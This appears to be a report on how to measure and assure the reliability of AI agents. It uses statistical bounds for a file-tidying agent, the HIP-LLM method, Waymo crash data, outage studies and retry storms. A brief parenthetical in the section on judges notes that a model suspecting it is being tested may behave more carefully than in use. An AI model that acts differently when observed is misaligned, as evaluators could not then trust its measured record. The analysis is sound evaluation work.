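A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence about the next one than one might expect. If all $n$ products of a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes in a row give 92%, which still leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new product misses its target.

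A simple design can support the stronger claim that a system is incapable of a certain failure. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is mostly evidence for this "probability of perfection", because its purpose is to avoid or remove faults altogether. Conservative Bayesian inference, which they and several colleagues have helped develop, combines this probability with a record of failure-free operation and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

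Suppose an engineer gives a probability of $\theta$ that the system can't fail in a given way, and has no opinion on how often it fails otherwise. Let $x$ be the chance that an imperfect system survives the test. The chance that the system survives a second period of the same length is then

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)x^2}{\theta + (1-\theta)x}.$$

The worst case lies between a system that fails often, which would probably have failed the test already, and one that almost never fails, which poses little danger. It occurs at $x = \sqrt{\theta}/(1+\sqrt{\theta})$, where the formula equals $2\sqrt{\theta}/(1+\sqrt{\theta})$.

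| Belief beforehand | At least this chance of an equally long clean period | At least this chance of one ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that it can't fail | 83% | 60% |
| 90% that it can't fail | 97% | 93% |

For comparison, the calculation from near ignorance gives 50% and 9%. The improvement is large, but as the future period gets longer, the guaranteed chance falls towards $\theta$, the belief held before the test. A short test therefore adds little support for a claim about a very long period of operation, which was also the conclusion in 1993.

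For an agent, the conclusion depends on whether anyone can justify a value for $\theta$, the probability that it is free of faults. A 50-line program that moves files to a recycle bin could plausibly have none. But nobody can reasonably assign a high probability of perfection to a language model that draws its words at random and has to handle whatever its users ask for. Even for simple programs, there is little evidence to base the probability on. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false.

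### One wrong deletion in a million actions

Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its file server, on the condition that it wrongly deletes data at most once in a million actions. By the rule of three, the agent has to complete 3 million actions without a wrong deletion to show with 95% confidence that it meets this condition. At 20 actions per run and 1,000 runs a day, this takes 150 days.

An agent that makes a wrong deletion once in 10 million actions, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing the test by making at least one.

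The actions also have to be independent, and actions within a run usually aren't. If an agent that misreads an instruction makes one wrong deletion and stops, 150,000 clean runs are enough. If it makes a wrong deletion at each of the 20 steps, one bad run does 20 times the damage, so the company needs 3 million clean runs.

Testers can save effort by concentrating on deletions. If only 1% of actions delete anything, the limit becomes one wrong deletion in 10,000, and testers would need 30,000 correct deletions in a row to support it. But the test cases would have to include the situations in which an agent deletes something without being asked, and those are hard to list in advance.

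A model update can reset the count of trouble-free actions to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so being strictly confident in the repaired version requires running it. Anthropic changed Claude Code about every three weeks in the spring of 2026. At that pace, the file agent would complete 420,000 actions between changes. If none were wrong deletions, that would support an upper limit of about seven wrong deletions per million actions. The company could count some of the earlier record if it had good reason to think the update was harmless, but its case for reliability would then depend heavily on that reason.

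**A changed operational profile** weakens the bound without any change to the agent. Suppose 1% of the actions in the test involved folders shared between departments. The 3 million clean actions then include only 30,000 in shared folders, so the agent could still go wrong on one in 10,000 of those. If shared folders later make up 20% of the work, the overall rate could be as high as 20 in a million. In general, if $w_i$ is the share of each kind of work in the test and $w_i'$ its share in use, the bound becomes

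$$\frac{3}{n}\,\max_i \frac{w_i'}{w_i}.$$

For a kind of work that never came up in the test, the ratio is infinite and the test gives no bound at all.

**An unreliable judge** of success is harder to correct for. With 3 million actions, the company will probably use a program or another model to look for wrong deletions. If the judge misses half of them, the test has to be twice as long, and if it misses nine in ten, ten times as long. This assumes that the misses are random. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of wrong deletion, for instance because the file's name suggests that it was temporary, no number of actions will reveal it. The judge can also err in the other direction. If it flags one harmless action in a thousand, people will have 3,000 false alarms to check. (A model that suspects it is being tested can spoil the count too, if it behaves more carefully than it would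 in use.)

| Situation | Actions needed to support one in a million |
|---|---|
| Same agent, same work, perfect judge | 3 million |
| One wrong deletion during the test | 4.7 million in total |
| Judge misses half of the wrong deletions | 6 million |
| Judge misses nine in ten | 30 million |
| Shared folders rise from 1% to 20% of the work, test keeps the old mix | 60 million |
| Model update, earlier record discarded | 3 million more |

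The problems multiply. With a judge that misses half and a test in the old mix, the company would need 120 million actions.

Changing the design would work better. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in small, separate parts of a system, and they cite a British guideline against assuming that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Suppose a simple gate in the scaffold stops all but one in 10,000 of the wrong deletions that the agent attempts. The agent can then meet the original target if it attempts a wrong deletion in fewer than one in 100 actions. By the rule of three, testing this design would take about 300 agent actions with no attempted wrong deletions and 30,000 successful blocks by the gate, roughly a hundredth of the original test. However, those 30,000 test cases have to resemble the mistakes the agent really makes.

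### HIP-LLM

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks a model solved. In November 2025, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* introduced HIP-LLM, a method that uses such results to estimate the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, for a stated operational profile (the mix of tasks expected in use).

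HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain from the test results there and in the rest of the domain, so results on other coding tasks improve the estimate for basic Python when a model has had few tests in it. Results in coding don't affect the estimate for reading comprehension, because the method treats domains as independent. It then weights the success rates by how often each kind of task occurs in use.

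The method also accepts vague prior beliefs. An assessor who thinks a model succeeds on "80% to 90%" of tasks needn't choose one exact starting belief, because HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for a range of them and reports the highest and lowest results. As a simplified example, suppose a model solved 9 tasks out of 10. An assessor with no prior opinion would estimate its success rate at 83%. One who started with an expectation of 90%, held as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier tasks, would estimate 90%. The report should then give the range from 83% to 90%. If the model had solved 900 tasks out of 1,000, both assessors would estimate 90%.

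The researchers tested four models on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. Their most useful result is that the operational profile, the mix of tasks a model receives in use, affects some models' success rates much more than others'. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. Its success rate is 87% if nine in ten questions resemble the first benchmark and the rest resemble the second, and 59% if the proportions are reversed. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 89% to 85%. A single benchmark average would hide this difference between the models.

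The rankings are less trustworthy. The paper places GPT-4o second overall, with an expected success rate above 80% on the next task, but its own accuracy figures and weights give GPT-4o about 68%, the lowest of the four.

In simulations with a known true reliability of 58.6%, HIP-LLM was also no more accurate than simpler methods. With small samples and the correct operational profile, its central estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the prior, while a basic method that ignored links between subdomains was off by 0.8 points. HIP-LLM's advantage is that it shows how much the estimate depends on prior beliefs, though this dependence nearly disappeared with larger samples.

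For the file agent, the choice of prior would still matter. After 3 million clean actions there are no failures to learn from, so two assessors with different but defensible priors could expect failure rates of one in 3 million and one in 30 million. HIP-LLM would report that disagreement, which is better than hiding it, but couldn't resolve it.

The method also doesn't yet apply to agents. It assumes that tasks are independent, so the paper explicitly excludes agents whose memory or tools link one task to the next. Its operational profiles are based on benchmark sizes rather than real use, and it doesn't model mistakes by the judge. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 47.1% to 49.4% when a coding task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed.

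### Driverless cars and their miles

Driverless cars are learned systems too, and their operators know how far they have driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers on similar streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
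| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 67 million miles, so by the rule of three its rate there is very likely below 0.045 per million miles, compared with 0.15 for human drivers. It also had none in Atlanta, but in only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound there is 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

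Waymo calculated these figures itself, though from crash reports that US regulators require and publish. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The comparison is still difficult because Waymo has to report even minor contact, while people leave an estimated 32% of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this underreporting only in the "any injury" row.

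Waymo's record in Los Angeles looks very different when crashes are counted per mile rather than in total. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell.

A good crash rate can miss important failures. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, so its comparison had little bearing on the freeway failures. The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software, so they are strong evidence about the service so far but weaker evidence about the current version.

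Nobody can make a table like Waymo's for agents in general, partly because providers have no comparable duty to report failures and seldom publish how many runs or actions their agents complete. For driverless taxis, even the number of rides is public. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 Waymo rides in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

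Publishing the counts wouldn't be enough, because an agent's actions vary much more than miles of driving do. One action may read a file and the next may delete a database. An agent's errors can also be harder to recognise than car crashes, since a wrong refund can look exactly like a right one. And there is hardly any human benchmark, because few companies know how often their own staff delete the wrong file. A single company can still build a useful denominator for one agent and one kind of harm, for example by logging every deletion and having people check a random sample.

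## What sets off outages in software services, and in services built on language models?

Even an agent that makes no mistakes is useless while it can't reach its model. The fourth prediction is that changes, such as a new model version or an edited prompt, will set off most of an agent service's outages. This prediction is based on studies of ordinary software, which use quite different counting methods.

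### Four decades of outage studies

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed 166 failures that customers of Tandem Computers reported over seven months. Tandem built machines that keep running when a part breaks, and its 2,000 or so systems averaged one reported failure every 7.8 years each. Gray thought customers reported only about half of their failures. About a third of the reported failures came from new products that still had their early bugs. Gray excluded these, along with some disc failures, and sorted the remaining 107 by cause. System administration accounted for 42% (including 25% from maintenance), software for 25%, hardware for 18%, and the environment, mostly power cuts, for 14%.

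By these figures, about half of the failures involved a new product or maintenance on an old one. That is probably a little high, because Gray blamed maintenance whenever a system failed during it, usually on circumstantial evidence. He also found that many outages came from known bugs whose fixes customers hadn't installed yet. These findings lead to contradictory advice ("never change it and change it ASAP!"). Like Adams, he recommended installing a software fix only if the bug was already causing outages.

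For *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) read the internal problem reports of three internet services and found 138 failures that users could have noticed. Operator error was the leading cause at two of the services. At the third, which had simpler software and changed it less often, network problems caused 76% of the failures. More than half of the operator errors at each service were configuration mistakes, and most happened during routine changes such as upgrading software or replacing hardware.

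Machines broke at least as often as operators made mistakes, but a spare machine can take over from a broken one. At one service, 296 component failures led to only 40 service failures for this reason. A spare doesn't help when every machine reads the same wrong configuration file. Redundancy therefore keeps most hardware faults out of the outage statistics, while operators' mistakes remain. Gray had seen the same at Tandem, where fewer than one in 1,000 hardware faults interrupted service.

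*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news stories and public reports to study 597 outages at 32 services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud, from 2009 to 2015. The cause was known for only 242 of the outages. Some had several causes, so there were 340 cause labels in total. Upgrades made up 16% of the labels, network failures and bugs 15% each, and configuration 10%. These shares understate how often each cause was involved, because one outage can have several labels. Upgrades played a part in 22% of the 242 outages, and upgrades or configuration problems in about a third.

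Companies that study their own outages have better records of them. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams. According to a talk about the study (Satarin, 2023), bugs in code or configuration caused 40% of them. The other 60% had causes such as infrastructure, failed deployments and other services that Teams depends on. Engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents by rolling back to an earlier version. A rollback seldom helps unless a change caused the problem, so changes probably set off at least a fifth of the incidents. The sample leaves out about 35% of incidents because they had no complete written review.

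In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's engineers attribute a much higher share of outages, roughly 70%, to changes in a live system. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lower figures, because a company can check what it had just deployed after every outage, while a news story may mention only that the network failed. Changes are among the largest triggers in these studies, but only Google's figure supports the claim that they set off most outages.

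### Triggers, causes and human error

The event that starts an outage is often a poor explanation of it. *Incidents*, an analysis of several hundred incidents from 2018, sorts them by "trigger" rather than "root cause" because most incidents have several causes, and the trigger may only have exposed them. Canva, an online design service, had an outage when it deployed a new version of its editor page. *The danger of overreaction* explains that nothing was wrong with the new version. The deployment triggered an overload that brought the system down, so checking the new code more carefully wouldn't have prevented the outage.

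"Human error" is an especially unreliable category. Gray's administration category covers 42% of failures, and Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025) relabels it "human error". Gunawi and colleagues put human error at 4%. People may make fewer errors now that services automate more of their work, but the labelling rules also differ greatly. Gray counted a failure under administration if it happened during maintenance, whereas Gunawi and colleagues used the human label only if a report explicitly blamed a person. If a report mentioned "a configuration problem", they labelled it as configuration, even though somebody may have typed the wrong setting. Automation also moves some mistakes into scripts. In one case that Gunawi and colleagues studied, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled machines that still held live data.

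One of the services that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied lost its entire database of problem reports during the study. Its tape backups had not worked for a year and a half because of a configuration problem, which staff considered minor because a second machine held a copy. One night the disk with the main copy failed, and later that evening an operator who didn't know about the failure wiped the second machine. Oppenheimer and colleagues count this as operator error but call it understandable. Blaming the operator for the last step would not fix the backups or the lack of warning about the failed disk.

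When an agent takes the operator's place, as has already happened in some recorded incidents, "the agent deleted the database" will be just as incomplete an explanation.

### Recovery code that nobody tested

Large services contain code to handle failures of their parts, but that code is often faulty. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines a random sample of 198 severe failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. It focuses on the 48 catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users.

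In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Many of the mistakes were trivial. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code was empty, only logged a message, shut down the whole cluster in response to an overly general error, or contained a note such as "TODO". In another 23%, almost any test that ran the code would have exposed the mistake. Error-handling code seldom runs in normal use, so its faults can stay hidden for years, like the rarely triggered ones in Adams's table.

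These figures don't measure what share of all outages comes from bad error handling, because Yuan and colleagues drew their sample from software bug databases, which seldom include wrong configurations. Even so, 23% of the 198 failures occurred only after a configuration change, and most of those changes were valid ones that turned on a rarely used feature.

Gunawi and colleagues found similar problems with backup equipment. Some services had generators that failed to start, or software that couldn't switch to a backup network. A backup helps only if the service also detects the failure and switches over correctly.

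The simplest form of recovery is to restart the program. Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are "soft", meaning that the failed operation will usually work if the program restarts and tries again. He reasoned that testing and use would already have removed the faults that cause a failure every time. Restarting is still a standard remedy for ordinary services, but restarting an agent can itself cause a failure.

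### When the model doesn't answer

Most agents depend on a model that runs in someone else's data centre. Outsiders usually know little about why such a service fails. Cars have official bodies that evaluate their reliability, but cloud services have no standard evaluation, as *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, had access to Microsoft's internal records. They classified all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs language models and some other AI models for customers. ("Inference" means running a trained model to get an answer.)

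| Where the incident arose | Incidents | Share | Most common problems within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, which runs the model | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40%), exhausted resources (29%), crashes (12%) |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates (26%), faulty machines (19%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers, the data sent along with a request (81%) |
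| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during rollouts (33%) |

Timeouts and exhausted resources account for about 65 incidents, or 42% of the total. In Gunawi's data, overload played a part in 13% of the outages with a known cause. The two samples are very different, and a timeout can have causes other than overload, but overload plausibly plays a part in a larger share of outages in language model services, because they need scarce, expensive processors and the computation each request requires varies greatly with the length of the text.

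The table gives little information about what set the incidents off. If an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues counted only the one mentioned first in its summary, so an update that made the engine run out of memory could count as an engine failure. Wrong configurations of templates, headers and outputs account for about 33 incidents, or 21%. The share set off by changes could be lower, because some of those settings may have been wrong for a long time, or higher, because the engine group may include other incidents that began with a change.

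In 48% of the incidents, engineers only watched until the problem passed. Another 28% needed an urgent fix to the code or configuration. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. But 96% of all the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address where customers send requests for a particular model. An operator with a tested way to switch to a second model could have kept working through many of them.

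On some long requests, the outer part of the service stopped waiting and reported a timeout, although the engine later finished the answer. Sending the answer in pieces as the model writes it keeps the connection alive. After Microsoft introduced this and similar measures, timeouts for one customer fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47%. Three-quarters of the incidents involved models that don't do long reasoning before they answer. Timeouts may well be a larger problem for agents, because they often use models that reason at length.

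### Restarts that break working agents

Companies usually package an agent in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes may restart a container after a crash or replace it during an update, and replacing it deletes any files stored inside. The agent may be halfway through a long job or waiting for a manager to approve a payment when this happens.

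Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source agent systems that use LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. They compared the toolkit's documentation with that of the platforms and derived 14 guarantees that a deployment must provide, such as keeping saved conversations through a restart. They then checked each system's code and settings for the guarantees that applied to it.

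| Ordinary event | What goes wrong | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Saved conversations, paused runs or memories disappear | 99 of 265 (37%) |
| Replacement of the container | The same | 110 of 265 (42%) |
| Restart during a wait for human input | The paused run disappears | 23 of 56 (41%) |
| Interruption of a background run | The system has no means of resuming it | 54 of 61 (89%) |
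| Shutdown, with LangGraph's own server | The platform kills the agent before it can finish its work | 8 of 8 |
| Sudden kill | Rented computing resources may keep running | 14 of 22 (64%) |

In the shutdown case, LangGraph's server allows up to 180 seconds for current work to finish, but Docker by default kills a container after 10 seconds. Both behave as documented, and the fault arises from combining them, so testing the agent or the platform alone would miss it.

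To test whether these problems occur in practice, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and deliberately restarted, replaced or killed them. They had predicted 16 failures from the code, and 14 happened. All seven systems that they expected to pass and that gave a clear result did pass. The two wrong predictions were both about one system, whose ready-made container included safeguards not visible in its public code.

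Resuming an interrupted run can also repeat work. In the tests, LangGraph's server repeated the interrupted step. Another system couldn't resume at all, and sending the request again repeated the whole run. If a refund agent restarts just after sending a payment, it may send the payment twice. Gray's remedy avoided this by combining retries with transactions, which undo half-finished work in a database before each retry. Transactions can't undo an agent's emails or bank transfers, so its developers have to mark each action in a way that makes a repeat have no effect. Mastouri and colleagues found only five repairs that did this.

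They searched public code histories and found 122 repairs for failures of this kind, a third of them only partial. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish before a shutdown, 11 told the agent to finish its work but left the ten-second limit in place. As in the systems Yuan and colleagues studied, developers had written recovery code that would fail when needed.

The systems are public projects, some of them probably demonstrations, and companies may deploy their own agents more carefully. The shares also count systems that have a flaw, not the failures it causes, and a system that loses its memory on every restart does little harm if it restarts once a year.

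### Ordinary outages and long runs

Most downtime in an agent service probably has the same causes as downtime in any web service. In Microsoft's data, only about ten of the 156 incidents (7%) came from problems specific to running models, such as the engine's store of intermediate results or invalid model output. The rest were timeouts, overload, crashes, faulty machines and wrong settings. This count is rough, because much of the overload comes from the large amount of computing power that models need. It also covers only the model service, not outages in an agent's scaffold and tools.

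The same outage does more damage to an agent than to a website, because an agent's run lasts longer. If outages of length $L$ begin once every $T$ hours on average, a run of length $d$ has a chance of about

$$\frac{L + d}{T}$$

of meeting one. Gray describes conventional systems of his day that failed every two weeks for about 90 minutes. A web request that takes half a second would meet such an outage 0.4% of the time, and an eight-hour agent run 2.8% of the time. Planned restarts have no such effect on a web service that can finish its requests first. But if an operator restarts an agent once a day without saving its progress, 2% of half-hour runs and a third of eight-hour runs will be cut off. An agent that can save its progress and wait would only be delayed.

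Neither Microsoft's incident categories nor the container study measures whether changes set off most outages of agent services, so that is still unknown. The container study does show that an update can interrupt or erase an agent's work even if the new version has no bugs. Changes can also make a service worse without causing an outage, as three changes to Claude Code did in the spring of 2026.

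## How does a local fault become a wide outage?

Most incidents in large services stay small. In Microsoft's records of its model service, 96% of incidents affected a single endpoint. The fifth prediction is that when a local fault does spread, it will spread through something many agents share, such as a model provider or a login service. Engineers know most about faults that spread by overload, because load is easy to measure and large operators often publish reports on their worst outages.

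### From one server to the next

Large services divide their work among many servers, and when one server fails, the others take over its share. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 850, or 85 each. If one fails, the other nine get about 94 each, which is within their limit. If a second fails, the remaining eight get about 106 each, which is over it. If the overload then crashes one of those, the last seven get about 121 each and soon crash too.

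If $n$ servers each run at a share $u$ of their capacity, up to $n(1-u)$ of them can fail without harm, because the others can handle the rerouted load. If more fail, rerouting overloads the remaining servers and causes them to fail too.

Overload can also spread between data centres. On 5 October 2026, a partial network failure cut some connections between one region and the databases behind GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for developers. According to Network Incidents, a website that explains outages, calls to the databases piled up while waiting to time out and exhausted the service's memory. GitHub moved the jobs to a healthy region, which then became overloaded too.

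### Retry storms

A program that gets no answer to a request usually sends it again. This works well after a brief network fault, but if the service is overloaded, every retry adds to the overload. Microsoft attributed a long Outlook outage in November 2024 to a change that had caused "an influx of retry requests", according to ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Outage Analysis* (2024).

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Its users' programs retry up to three times if they get no answer within ten seconds. A fault cuts the service's capacity to 500, so the queue grows by 300 requests a second. Requests that arrive after the first 17 seconds wait more than ten seconds. From second 27, every answer comes too late and every program retries.

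| Seconds after the fault | New requests per second | Retries per second | Requests in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 37 | 800 | 1,600 | 19,000 |
| 47 | 800 | 2,400 | 38,000 |
| 60 (fault repaired) | 800 | 2,400 | 74,000 |
| 120 | 800 | 2,400 | 206,000 |

Repairing the fault after a minute doesn't end the outage. The service can again handle 1,000 requests a second, but it now receives 3,200. It works at full speed on requests whose senders have given up, so nobody gets a useful answer. Brooker (2021) describes this condition as "Up, but down. Working, but broken." If engineers had repaired the fault after 15 seconds, no request would have waited more than six seconds, and the queue would have cleared by itself in less than half a minute.

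### Failures that outlast their cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a common framework for metastable failures, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, distinguish stable systems, which can recover from a temporary overload by themselves, from vulnerable ones, which work normally until a large enough trigger tips them over. With $D$ new requests a second, up to $r$ retries for each and a capacity of $C$, the service in the example is stable only if

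$$D(1 + r) < C.$$

If a system can handle 1,000 requests a second and clients retry each failed request three times, the system is safe from every trigger only below 250 new requests a second. Between 250 and 1,000, it is vulnerable. To stay safe, its operator would have to leave three-quarters of the capacity unused, which explains why operators choose to run their systems in the vulnerable state.

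Besides retries, the loss of a cache (a store of recent answers) can cause a wide outage. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle, and it may be too slow to refill the cache.

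Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They found 21 of these by searching more than 600 public incident reports, according to a talk by Huang (2022). Metastable failures therefore made up only a few percent of the reports, but they included at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The longest of the 21 lasted more than three days. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% had a trigger such as a faulty deployment or an undetected bug, and about 35% began with a surge in load. Some reports lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge which failures qualified.

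In more than half of the cases, engineers turned away work to recover. In the example, they would have to refuse more than 550 of every 800 new requests until the queue cleared. Restarting the service with an empty queue would give less than five seconds of normal operation before waits again exceeded ten seconds. Preventing the overload is much less disruptive. If users' programs limited retries to 10% of their traffic, the load could never exceed 880 requests a second. The service would also recover if it answered the newest requests first, because it would complete 1,000 useful requests a second and receive only 800 new ones.

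These failures are becoming easier to predict. Bronson and colleagues wrote that they are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict, but *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows on a simple example how an engineer can build a model that predicts when a service is vulnerable.

The AWS outage of October 2025 is a clear case of metastable failure, although AWS doesn't use the word "metastable". According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an address-updating program interfered with each other and left a database service, DynamoDB, without an internet address. AWS restored the address after 2 hours 37 minutes. By then, the system that manages AWS's rented servers had lost its registrations for many of them, because renewing a registration required DynamoDB. It tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed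 out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and the registrations were complete three hours after the address was restored.

Further backlogs then delayed network settings for new servers, so automatic health checks failed on working equipment, and other automation took that equipment out of service. The event lasted 14½ hours, nearly 12 of them after AWS had repaired the original fault.

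### The Exchange Online outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a larger outage hit Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes by Microsoft's count. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) calls it one of the biggest in the history of Microsoft 365.

The underlying fault dated from four months earlier, in July, when Microsoft changed Windows on the gateway servers that handle all connections to Exchange Online. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which combines Microsoft's explanation with traffic data from internet providers, describes the fault as lock contention, in which parts of a program wait for each other to use something that only one can use at a time. Contention increased with the number of processor cores in a server, and Microsoft missed the problem because it had run its load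 tests on servers with fewer cores.

In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says three conditions together triggered the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service) had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. It says this combination would have been within normal limits without the fault. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was unavailable, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual even before the Teams traffic was added.

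As Microsoft's servers locked up, automatic rerouting sent their traffic to others, which then locked up too. Infoblox saw traffic collapse in Santiago and Chicago at about 17:34 UTC. Over the next eight minutes, most US and Canadian locations went down. By 17:49, half of the 32 locations that went down had lost more than half of their normal traffic. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such failures, but the partitions didn't contain this one, and more than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding.

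Then the waiting traffic kept the servers down. Connection attempts rose as much as 68% above normal as Outlook programs and phones kept retrying, while responses fell about 73% below normal. At the peak, there were about six times as many attempts per response as usual. Servers that Microsoft restarted were "immediately overwhelmed", and its automated recovery couldn't handle a failure this broad. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the usual tools for undoing a change didn't help, because the change was months old.

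Engineers began installing a corrected version at 07:20 UTC the next morning. They restored servers in large groups, sometimes more than half of a region at once, presumably because the waiting traffic would have overloaded a smaller number. Infoblox saw traffic begin to return at about 11:20, and the impact ended at 16:10, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Some emails never arrived, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

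All three mechanisms played a part, as overload passed between servers, retries added to it, and the backlog hindered recovery. Infoblox calls the outage a metastable failure, which fits the fact that the American peak had passed hours before service returned. But the fault remained in the servers until the morning, so the waiting traffic alone might not have kept healthy servers down.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive mostly kept working because they could switch to another gateway. Exchange Online had no alternative route, so the outage affected it much more.

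### What agents add to the load

The extra load in these outages came from ordinary software, such as email programs, but agents could easily create the same conditions.

An agent can retry at several levels. The code that calls the model may retry a failed request, the scaffold may repeat the step, and a supervising agent may start the whole run again. If each of these three levels makes up to four attempts, a limit that looks modest to the developer who set it, one request can become $4^3 = 64$ requests.

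Repeating an agent's run also takes much more computation than repeating a web request. Suppose an outage interrupts 1,000 runs of 20 steps each, on average halfway through. If the agents can't save their progress, the provider has to repeat 10,000 steps while it is trying to recover.

Many products may depend on one model provider. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists an Anthropic outage on 13 November 2026, the day after the Exchange failure began. The Anthropic outage affected the company's chat service, its coding agent and the API that other companies' products use to access its models. Hochstein could find no published details of how it happened. A company whose agents all used those models would have had trouble with every agent at once. Providers also depend on other companies' services. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) names OpenAI among the organisations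 that Microsoft's November outage affected.

Switching to another provider during an outage can protect a single company, but it works less well if many companies switch at once. Suppose one provider handles 60% of all requests and another handles 40% but has capacity for 50%. If half of the first provider's customers switch during an outage, the second receives 70% and may fail too. GitHub's healthy region failed in much the same way. An operator could reduce this risk by reserving capacity in advance or by letting unimportant runs wait.

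Agents also act faster than people can intervene. If 100 agents each take an action every five seconds, they take 12,000 actions in the ten minutes someone might need to notice a problem and work out how to stop them. Ordinary automation already poses the same risk. After its outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer (a system that distributes requests among servers) can remove when health checks fail. A similar limit would suit agents, such as a maximum number of deletions or restarts per minute across all of them.

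How fast agents act and how often they retry affect the load they put on other systems, and operators can test this with the same models and load tests they use for other software. Software data should therefore be a good guide to how overload spreads among agents.

### Breaking an agent's tools on purpose

Engineers have long tested services by fault injection, deliberately causing faults to see what happens. In *ChaosLLM* (2025), Iannillo injected faults into the tools of a simple agent. The agent had five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill or converting euros to dollars, and could use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Iannillo ran each task three times for every combination of three OpenAI models and five kinds of fault, for a total of 225 runs.

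| Fault in the tool | Correct | Wrong answer without warning | Timeout | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to answer | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Never answers | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled answer | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong answer | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

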